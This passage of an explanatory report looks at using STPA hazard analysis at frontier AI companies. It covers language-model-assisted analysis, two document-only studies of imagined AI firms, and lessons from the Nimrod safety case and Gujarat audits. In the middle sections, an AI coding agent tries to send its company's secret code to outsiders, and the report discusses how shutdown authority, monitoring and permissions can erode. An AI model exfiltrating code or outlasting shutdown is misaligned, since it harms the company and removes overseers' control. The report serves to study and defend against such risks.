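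The amount of support needed is less clear, but a controlled experiment suggests that beginners can do useful work on small problems if they have good instructions. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students applied STPA and two older methods, FMEA and fault tree analysis, to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards through combinations of causes.

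The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found no method significantly easier to use or understand than the others. These results, from another university, support part of what STPA's developers say about it. But the researchers counted requirements, and a longer list is not necessarily better. They also gave every group step-by-step guidelines and full documentation of each system, which spared the students the part of the work that takes longest in industry.

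Thomas and Young describe what can happen without such help. They audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, and they used the vocabulary of STPA, but the project was not producing what its sponsors expected. The auditors scored it against a standard for STPA that SAE, an engineering standards body, had published in March 2025. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero, meaning the team had not addressed them at all. Another ten scored 1 out of 3, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply.

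Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control. They recommend two to five days of teaching, then a first project with a facilitator. For projects with serious consequences, they would also require certified practitioners and a formal sign-off by a lead STPA engineer. They say the US Air Force took a week or two to follow the basic steps before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

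Thomas teaches STPA and Young is a consultant, so they have an interest in finding that people need teachers and consultants. Thomas (2020) was already telling beginners in *Introduction to STPA* that proficiency takes practice with a qualified instructor. The project also began before the standard existed, which makes the scores look harsher than they should. Still, the diagnosis fits what happened at Google, where people with nothing to sell found that graduates of a three-day workshop rarely started alone. The students in Stuttgart had clear guidance and small problems, which the government engineers lacked, so guidance seems to matter more than talent, at least at first.

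There is less evidence about AI companies. Mylius cites case studies by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who used STPA to trace how losses could arise in narrow AI systems. These studies show that researchers can apply the method to AI, but not how well a product team would learn it between launches.

Mylius proposes a small trial. A company would assign one or two people to a single threat model and have them learn STPA through training or private study. They would interview colleagues who know the system, draw the control structure and identify loss scenarios. Then they would compare their results with the risks the company had already identified, and record how long the work took, how many scenarios were new and how serious they were. Google's published figures lack such a comparison. If the trial went well, the company could reuse parts of the analysis for other threat models, and companies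 could share common elements through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Mylius points out that a company that lacks skill in STPA can pay for courses or hire experts. Google's experience suggests starting with an expert. Holthaus advises other software companies to bring in a facilitator for the first analysis and then develop their own training with their own examples. Google's in-house experts now do much of what a consultant would do. They come from outside the team and ask about things its members take for granted, without the confidentiality problems of hiring a consultant. But they can't offer the public an independent opinion, because Google employs them. That hardly matters for an outage in Google Maps, since everyone can see whether the map works. An AI company that wants people to believe its account of a rare and catastrophic risk would still need someone from outside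 the company.

### Whether language models can do the work

If a language model could do most of an STPA, a company would need fewer experts, whether outside or in-house. Much of the method is repetitive, and researchers have been trying to automate it for some time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents software that uses a language model to help finish an analysis and track the links between its entries. Its developers tried the software on real STPA models that engineers and researchers had built.

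Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, restricted the language model more tightly. Their tool creates four empty slots for every order a controller can give, one for each way the order could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a category, though it can still fill one badly. Tetteh and colleagues write that tools without such restrictions commonly cite safety standards that don't exist, write constraints too vague to test and keep no record of how they reached a result.

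To test the tool, the researchers had it run STPA on its own design and checked whether it would arrive at 29 principles for a safe analysis tool, such as logging every call to the language model. It recovered 26 of them with two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, and 15 with a weaker pair of models. The test was fairly lenient, because the scoring software looked for matching words and the models' instructions seem to have included the principles. In a separate test, though, the tool raised the most hazards of this kind when it had no such instructions. The gap between the two pairs suggests that better models do better analyses, and models have improved since the study came out in July.

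The same study gives reasons not to trust the output too quickly. When the researchers first compared analyses by different models, their software reported complete disagreement only because the models had named the same controllers differently. An early result that looked like a large improvement disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

Other engineers are more cautious. Hildebrandt, in *From Guardrails to Workflows*, considers AI-generated material still too inconsistent and opaque for safety-critical use, but sees promise in using it to help analysts, for example by generating scenarios. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, also predicts large efficiency gains but warns that the results may fall short of the quality such systems need.

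These doubts may not last, since they concern errors that better models make less often. Google's experience raises a different problem, which is that if a model writes the whole analysis from the design documents, nobody has to answer questions about the system. Klein called STPA a "question-prompting engine", and much of its value at Google came from making people answer. This was harder than filling in the tables. Snover recalled in the podcast that when analysts asked a team what its system was supposed to do, the team often said nothing.

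An AI company's own agents have a large advantage over a consultant because they could read the code, the test results and years of internal messages. They might well find an early-access channel that isn't on any organisation chart. They would be less likely to find out that a committee member had doubts and kept quiet, because that may not be written down anywhere. The agents could also interview people, some of whom might be franker with an agent than with a colleague, or much less frank if they thought their managers would read the transcript.

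An AI model may be most promising as a facilitator for people like Google's workshop graduates, who knew the steps but never started. It could prompt them with the next question, reject a hazard that is really a cause and point out an empty slot. Mylius's trial would be a good place to test this. Two teams could work on the same threat model, one with a human facilitator and the other with an AI model, and the company could compare the scenarios each found.

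## Two STPA studies of AI companies made from public documents

Two research projects analysed the hazards of frontier AI companies using only published documents, unlike the work of Google's analysts. No company commissioned either project, and each examines an imaginary company, so the findings describe what could go wrong at a firm of this kind rather than what has gone wrong at a particular one.

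### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius did the earlier study in 2025 on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He worked from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company, and that might try to send the company's secret code to outsiders. He had some help with the sketch, since Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the project, had co-written it. John Thomas of MIT was among the reviewers.

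Mylius listed six possible losses for the company but analysed only one, the loss of its intellectual property. He also analysed only one of 18 hazards, and wrote scenarios for four unsafe control actions, which he chose for variety and not because they were the most dangerous.

One of the four is mainly about the organisation. In Mylius's scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send code out but delays shutting the agent down. The research leaders resist the shutdown because they want to finish a high-priority project, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The team persuades itself that it can let the agent finish under closer monitoring. The decision-makers worry more about delaying the research than about the leak. The code gets out, and everyone learns that business priorities can override the shutdown procedure.

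The analysis ties commercial pressure to a particular order, so the company can check whether its security staff could shut the agent down if the head of research objected. That makes it more useful than a general guess that commercial pressure would be a problem, which anyone who has worked in a company might have made. Mylius could raise the question about the security staff but had nobody to ask.

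Mylius concluded that the safety case would give more assurance if it addressed the factors he had found. He also acknowledged that the safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding omissions in it does not prove much about STPA. His proposed trial inside a company would be a better test of the method.

### About fifty gaps in the published rules

A year later, a broader study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), applied three methods to a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. Aurelio Carlucci is at the University of Oxford, Jakub Kryś works for SaferAI, an organisation that models AI risks, and Sean Fillingham and James Walpole are independent researchers. The four worked together through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring programme. They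 used "loss of control" to mean that people at the company could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes its AI systems make in time to prevent serious harm.

Their most concrete results come from System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that have been described but not built. The analyst starts from a document that describes who will run the system and how. AI companies do not publish one, so the team wrote its own, drawing on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their reports about particular models, and Californian and European law. The team then noted, for every order in the document, who gives it, what it acts on and what information comes back.

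The model has 21 rows and 15 controllers, of which six are people or groups of staff and nine are automated. Carlucci and colleagues counted about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The published material covers monitoring, access controls and code review in detail, but has much less about who writes the rules for these safeguards and who coordinates them. Four control actions had no named owner.

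| Control action with no named owner | What the published material does specify |
|---|---|
| Keep the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date | The security measures that enforce the policy |
| Assess catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarise it every quarter | A duty under California law |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model when confidence in it falls | That the company has some ability to do so |
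| Report safety incidents to the regulator | A deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |

Two of these are legal duties placed on the company rather than on a particular job, so it is not very surprising that no name appears. But somebody still has to do the work, and an outsider cannot check whether that person has the information and authority to do it.

The team also found descriptions of four mechanisms that limit what the agent can do, but no description of who writes the policy each one enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time. If the policies loosen a little every month, no one in the published structure has the job of noticing the total effect.

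Carlucci and colleagues also reported an imbalance in authority over deployment. A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart who can narrow a model's use. Their own table makes this less clear-cut, because it lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The remaining gap is that nobody has stated authority to pull back a model that staff are already using. This finding is narrower, but it concerns the authority a company would need most urgently in an emergency.

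It is also close to what Mylius found. He imagined security staff who could not enforce a shutdown, and Carlucci and colleagues could not establish who may order a pause. The agreement adds some support because the two studies used different documents, but it is not independent confirmation, since Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's paper and thank him for his comments.

The team modelled a generic company by combining the publications of several firms, so a task has an owner in the model even if only one firm names an owner for it. Any single company's published rules could easily have more gaps than this composite.

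The team's STPA was simpler, with three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer and the AI agent. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios and, in a separate run, grouped them into 35 types. Several of these types are familiar from other industries: someone knows the safe action but taking it would hurt them personally, two groups each assume that the other is watching, or staff react more slowly to a real alarm after many false ones. In the example the team discusses most fully, an order to stop the agent comes too late because the decision takes so long to pass through the organisation.

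The team used the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for ways ordinary work could combine to create a danger even though no part of the system had failed. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, drop monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the volume of agent-written code grew. Each decision could be reasonable, but all of them result from the same pressure for productivity, so the safeguards would weaken together. A company that relied on one safeguard to catch what another missed would then have less protection than it thought. A new model could cause a similar problem immediately if the company had tuned its monitoring to the old one.

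Carlucci and colleagues also say which patterns they rejected. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and another turned out to be ordinary software quality management. This makes the remaining patterns a little more credible, although nobody has confirmed that they occur at a real company.

### Where the public documents ran out

The team had worried that public information would be too limited for any of the three methods, but this "turned out to be less of a problem than we expected". AI companies publish a surprising amount about their internal safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, had reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts from its monitoring of coding agents over five months. Anthropic had written that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models. A patient reader who knows what a control structure needs can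 use such material to form specific questions about authority and feedback.

Answering the questions from public documents is harder, because a task with no published owner may still have one inside the company. The team acknowledges this and treats the absence from the public record as a finding in itself. It assumed that standard industry practices were in place even where no document mentioned them, and recorded a gap only when the missing information concerned governance. That rule is sensible, but another analyst could choose a different one and count 30 gaps or 80.

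To try to reduce this uncertainty, the team then compared the requirements from its model with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting. It judged whether a company met each requirement, violated it, or could not be assessed from the evidence. The paper explains this procedure but does not report the judgements, so readers cannot tell how many requirements remain unresolved.

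Published rules also describe work as managers imagine it, whereas FRAM normally depends on watching people do their jobs. Where a rule requires a human to review all code, reviewers might read carefully for an hour or only glance at it, and only somebody inside the company could find out which is usual. For the same reason, the gradual weakening of safeguards remains a hypothesis.

The team also did not rank its findings by severity or likelihood, which would have required incident histories, alert volumes and reviewer workloads. It argued that estimates based only on public material would look more precise than they were, and left the ranking to whoever applies the methods inside a company. This is honest, but a manager who receives 50 gaps and 35 types of scenario in no order of importance may not know where to begin.

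Both studies also chose the losses on the company's behalf. Mylius listed only losses to the company, such as lost research time, fines and damage to its reputation. Carlucci and colleagues added the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure, but neither list includes deaths. They acknowledged that this seems to understate the stakes, and left harm to society for an analysis of a larger system. In a commissioned analysis, the company and its regulators could insist on including such harm from the start.

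### What people inside can add

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that STPA analysts usually consult a system's designers, managers and operators. In that study, participants helped map the system, and the researchers used the map for the rest of the analysis.

A hospital study shows how much difference it makes to involve staff who use the system being analysed. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe et al., 2026) examined a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. Four medical physicists from outside the department led the STPA, mostly remotely, and worked with a small team of staff who used the machine. The physicists wrote 595 scenarios, deliberately ignoring existing safeguards. The hospital staff then rated every scenario and found 440 uninteresting, many because current practice already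 dealt with the problem. The two teams took 61 forward.

An AI company's staff might well discard a similar share of an outsider's list. Someone working only from public documents cannot tell which entries those are, so their analysis is likely to include many problems the company has already solved.

The hospital's sorting method has a weakness too. Hindmarsh and colleagues call the ratings subjective, because the staff judged scenarios partly by their recent experience and by where they thought the gaps were. People who trust a check will tend to dismiss a scenario in which it fails, so an outside analyst with access should take part in the sorting and see whether the check works.

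A system's designers can know it well and still miss flaws. Staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, learned STPA and used it to find flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed in instrumentation and control designs. But the NRC staff had the designs to work from, which neither of the AI studies did.

Access also mattered when researchers adapted STPA to AI products. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They chose these cases partly because they could work closely with the systems' developers. For the insulin pump, Rismani met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

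They found that the steps of STPA carried over to AI with some changes. The analyst should consider a wider range of losses, including privacy and creativity, and should expect a system's abilities to change faster than its safeguards after an update. An AI system's place in the control structure can also change. The sepsis warning is advice if a doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctor. The code is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask how the hospital uses it. Similarly, an AI company's documents may describe a monitoring tool as advisory when staff feel obliged to follow it.

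As a compromise on access, Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures, such as how much agent activity they monitor, how long staff take to act on an alert, and how many exceptions to the permissions are in force. The full operational data would go in confidence to an auditor, either a national AI safety institute or a firm under contract, because some of the details would help an attacker. With the full data, the auditor could check whether safeguards were weakening over time and rank the dangers, which the four researchers could not do. The public would have to trust the auditor's account of figures it could not see, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

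### Different analysts, different diagrams

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The two AI studies, both of an AI agent that writes code inside an AI company, differed in these ways, though they also used different sources. Mylius listed 14 entities and 18 hazards, while the later team's STPA had three controllers and eight hazards. The same team used 15 controllers when it analysed the published rules.

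These choices affect every later step of the analysis, because an analyst looks for unsafe orders only among those in the diagram. For this reason, Hindmarsh and colleagues considered it inappropriate to compare their results directly with earlier STPA studies of radiotherapy.

Even the same analyst may get different results when repeating an analysis. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured how consistent people's results were when they repeated an analysis using STPA or one of two other methods, and how closely the results matched a reference. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods scored only weak to moderate on both measures. The study did not compare separate teams, whose results would presumably vary at least as much.

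In McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, STPA did best of four methods against a benchmark analysis. It had the highest share of correct risks and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst applied each method, so the person who used STPA may have been better at the job.

Other methods have this problem too, so an AI company would not avoid it by choosing an older, quantitative one. Around 2000, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store in a project to find out why such analyses disagree. Amendola, Christou and Fiori (2002) reported that the ranking of dangerous scenarios could change greatly depending on whether a team considered probability.

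How much this variation between analysts matters depends on what the company wants from the analysis. If an analyst reports that nobody has authority to pause a model, the company can check, and it doesn't matter that another analyst would have missed it. But one team's list can't show that the company has found all its important hazards if a different team would have produced a substantially different list. STPA does at least record the analysts' choices, so a critic can see, for example, that an analyst left out the sales department and ask why.

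Variation between analyses is a good reason to commission two when the stakes are high. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that a related method achieved high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. Rismani and colleagues likewise suggest using several analysts, or deliberately diverse ones, and checking their lists against each other.

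Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed, which a single list does not. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in the same way. Suppose each team finds 40 hazards. If 32 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 32, or 50, and the teams have found 48 of them. If only 10 are the same, the estimate rises to 160, of which they have found 70. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will find the easy hazards. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard, a problem that made the language models in Tetteh and colleagues' experiment appear to disagree completely.

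The teams would need to finish their lists before comparing them, or the second team would tend to copy the first. Two full analyses also take twice as much staff time as one. To save time, two teams could draw the control structure separately, settle their differences with people who know the company, and let one team do the rest. Another option is to begin with a document-only study, which takes almost no company staff time, and base the interview questions on its gaps. Questions about the four control actions without an owner would be a good place to start.

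Finding two independent teams could be difficult. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to build a general guide to the ways people could lose control of AI systems. The group behind it included Fillingham and thanked Mylius for sharing his experience. People who learn from each other are likely to overlook the same things. A company that wanted an independent second opinion might do better to pair one of these researchers with a hazard analyst from aviation or nuclear power who had never worked on AI.

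## The Nimrod safety case: a hazard analysis left to contractors

The strongest argument against handing a hazard analysis to outsiders probably comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the first fire and smoke warnings came eleven minutes after refuelling and the last radio contact five minutes later. The aircraft then exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

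The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the hazard analysis for it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine what had gone wrong and who was responsible. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

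### How the fire started

A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried very hot air through a bay low in the fuselage, next to a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew air from it in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, got into the bay and touched the duct. He considered a leak from a fuel coupling the next most likely source.

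The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the ministry set up in 2010 after the review, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that, on the most likely account of the accident, nothing had broken. The valve that let the fuel out and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed, and the crew flew the aircraft correctly. The Mars Polar Lander failed in a similar way, and an analyst who looked only for broken parts could easily have missed both dangers.

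When the review came out, BAE said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the exact source of the fuel, but it does not affect Haddon-Cave's findings about the safety case, most of which came from the documents and the people who had worked on them.

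### Who analysed what

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The review's executive summary, which a training firm has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the work into three phases. In the first two, BAE listed the hazards and was supposed to assess them. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the contract and carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining risks. Aerossurance gives the cost as £400,000.

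BAE's analysts worked largely from old paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, whose author advised the British safety regulator on the review's lessons, repeats Haddon-Cave's description of the task as archaeology. The analysts looked for design records that would show the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for ways it might be unsafe. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in the work, and very few knew the safety case existed. Those who did would have struggled to consult it, because the only terminal with full access was at a BAE site.

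The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors that resulted.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | The duct was in routine use throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
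| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

These errors are better evidence than the accident that the ministry organised the work badly. A reviewer who knows where a fire started can always say that an analyst should have looked there. But the analysts could have learned before the accident that the duct was hot in flight, because the crews used it on every trip. One conversation with a flight engineer would probably have corrected that entry, and a walk around the aircraft would have corrected the first error.

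### The fatal hazard at handover

BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning it had not shown how to control them, and 30% "Unclassified". For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague note that further work was needed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

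QinetiQ was supposed to catch problems like these. It sent someone to the crucial meeting without an adequate briefing, asked no intelligent questions and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. It had also never clarified its role. The ministry was partly to blame for that, because its own plan called for an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case and it never properly appointed one. No independent person had examined the analysis, even though the arrangement appeared to provide for independent review.

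The ministry's team also checked very little, and Haddon-Cave wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking". It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or make sure that BAE talked to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in BAE's list, as Hazard H73. BAE had not properly assessed it and left it open and unclassified. In the third phase, the ministry's team rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The list did lack an important loss scenario, to use STPA's term. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the analysts failed to notice that fuel from an overflow valve could run back along the fuselage and into the bay, although people had already seen this happen in service.

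In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, giving the team a further warning while they could still have used it. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call", but nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

### How much of the failure came from outsourcing

In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "entirely outsourced". His own review does not quite support that, because the ministry's staff did the third phase and accepted the fatal risk. They relied on BAE's poor analysis, but they could have asked for a better one.

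Outsourcing caused some of the failure. BAE wanted to deliver a finished product, and the ministry had little way of knowing that it was unfinished except by reading it. An in-house analyst can also hide unfinished work, but colleagues who work on the same aircraft are more likely to notice it. BAE's distance from the crews also made it easier to leave them out, but did not make this inevitable. The student who guided the factory analysis in Leveson and Thomas's example was an outsider too, but drew on the factory's own specialists. The ministry could have insisted on something similar, and Haddon-Cave blamed it for not doing so.

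BAE was also an unusual outsider, because in 2001 it began looking for faults in an aircraft that its predecessors had designed and fitted with the duct. It had less practical knowledge than the RAF and was less detached than a consultancy with no history on the aircraft. A frontier AI company that both builds and runs its models doesn't have this division between manufacturer and operator.

Other causes would have damaged an in-house analysis too. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When analysts already believe they know the answer, the analysis becomes a formality, whoever employs them. The crews at Kinloss might have shared the belief, although they would at least have known the facts about the duct.

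BAE also rushed the work and took shortcuts, while the ministry's team was struggling with cuts. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were increasing demand for the Nimrod. Human Factors 101 mentions more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. The leader of the Nimrod team told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave treated these pressures as a significant cause of the team's failures but not an excuse for them.

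The cuts are hard to separate from the outsourcing because both were parts of the same programme. The ministry was moving work to industry while it lost engineers who could have judged the results. Aerossurance takes the review's warning about contractors to mean that a customer who outsources too much can no longer be an "intelligent customer", one who knows enough to tell good work from bad.

In 1998 one of the ministry's own teams reviewed the airworthiness of the Nimrod fleet and reported low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. In notes of a meeting that September, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Haddon-Cave thought the warnings had proved prescient. The later safety case lacked crew-room knowledge, but the episode also shows that managers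 can ignore an internal report as easily as an external one.

The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised in a Ministry of Defence statement and said that Haddon-Cave had identified "key areas where we have failed in our duty".

### "Home-grown" risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, provided that it brought them in-house and made them succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He wanted industry to stop writing them and front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role.

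He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because he thought an author who sets out to argue that an aircraft is safe will tend to find that it is. The purpose of a risk case would be to give reasonable confirmation that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the same test that OpenAI's team used for Codex.

The recommendation to bring the work in-house drew on more than one accident. Haddon-Cave complained that ministry teams routinely hired consultants who knew little about operating the equipment, might never have seen it, and produced thick reports partly to justify their invoices. He also cited the inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a senior railway inspector, Mr Brown, testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A report for the same inquiry found that employees who helped produce a safety case would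 feel it was theirs and support its arguments more strongly. This evidence is one inspector's experience and one report's opinion rather than a comparison of in-house and outsourced analyses, but it is consistent with what happened at Kinloss.

The Military Aviation Authority traces the idea that operators must be responsible for the hazard analysis to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. Cullen wrote that safety must be organised "by those who are directly affected by the implications of failure". He described a safety case as an operator's way of showing itself that its activities are safe. On that view, a company that buys a finished safety case misses most of the benefit, even if the consultant's work is excellent, because its own managers have not had to think the dangers through.

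Haddon-Cave still wanted independence, and made it one of four principles for the new system, along with leadership, people and simplicity. Human Factors 101 explains that he meant oversight free from operational pressures. He proposed an independent airworthiness authority to provide it, and recommended that the ministry sort out its relationship with BAE and QinetiQ. QinetiQ's conduct was a reason to make the checking more rigorous. An adviser who signs without reading is worse than none, because the ministry's team might have checked more carefully if it had not believed that QinetiQ was checking too.

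The government responded in December 2009. According to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, it accepted 62 of the 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle, and rejected four. One of the four was the proposal to rename safety cases, so the ministry still uses that term. The recommendation to bring safety cases in-house was not one of those rejected.

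### In-house analysis with an outside check

Later experience in the ministry suggests that moving the work in-house is not enough. In 2019 Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the part of the ministry that buys and maintains equipment, issued a notice after another fatal accident. A review had found possible shortcomings in how some of its own project teams managed safety, including the use of unsuitable tools. DE&S's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) told teams to use recognised structured techniques for complex systems, because weak ones could miss risks. These teams presumably knew their equipment better than a consultant would have, but some seem to have lacked skill in the method, which an outsider could have supplied.

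The aviation regulator's audits also showed that people in military aviation often did not understand how to develop and use a good safety case, especially when introducing new aircraft. Many safety cases were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. Habli (2020) warned of a "crisis of legitimacy" for safety cases in general, partly because so little was known about how closely practice matched the published methods. That lack of knowledge is also a reason not to generalise too much from Nimrod, which is a single, exceptionally bad case.

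The current military rule, Regulatory Article 1205, has one party own the safety case and another check it. The people accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft must use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. According to the regulator's manual, now in its third issue, this is because the operator understands the system. In response to a 2016 study, the regulator also agreed to endorse safety cases at important stages of a programme and before an aircraft joins the military register. This division seems better than having the regulator own each risk case, as Haddon-Cave had wanted, because the regulator would then be checking its own work.

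Major-hazard industry in Britain has a comparable division. The Cabinet Office's *Accidental fire or explosion at an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site* explains that operators of sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances have a legal duty to prevent accidents and limit their effects. The Health and Safety Executive enforces this duty. Civil aviation splits the ownership further, with the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each making a safety argument for the part they control. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood setting, which military aircraft often do not.

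All these systems depend on a checker who can criticise. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose 2008 article on the failings of safety cases Haddon-Cave recommended, wrote that a safety case needs one person with the skill to write it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing. QinetiQ had that second role for the Nimrod, but it had no clear instructions and did not read the reports, and nobody was in a position to notice. A rule that requires independent assessment would have to specify what the assessor must examine, or an assessor could comply without reading the reports.

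Researchers who study AI safety cases know this history. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites both the Nimrod Review and Kelly's article.

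## The Gujarat audit experiment: who chooses and pays the assessor

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod analysis without reading the reports. This case alone can't show whether it would have taken more care if somebody else had appointed it, paid it or checked its work. Finding that out requires putting many assessors on different terms and comparing their reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors measured pollution and did not analyse hazards, so the experiment provides evidence about assessors' honesty but little about their skill.

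### Plants that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

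But the plant chose the firm and paid it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the samples and making up the figures. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely looked at them, and industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up.

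### The new terms

The study included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new audit terms for two years, and the other 240 kept the ordinary system.

| | Ordinary system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
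| Re-checks | Very little oversight of any kind | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the audits match the re-checks |

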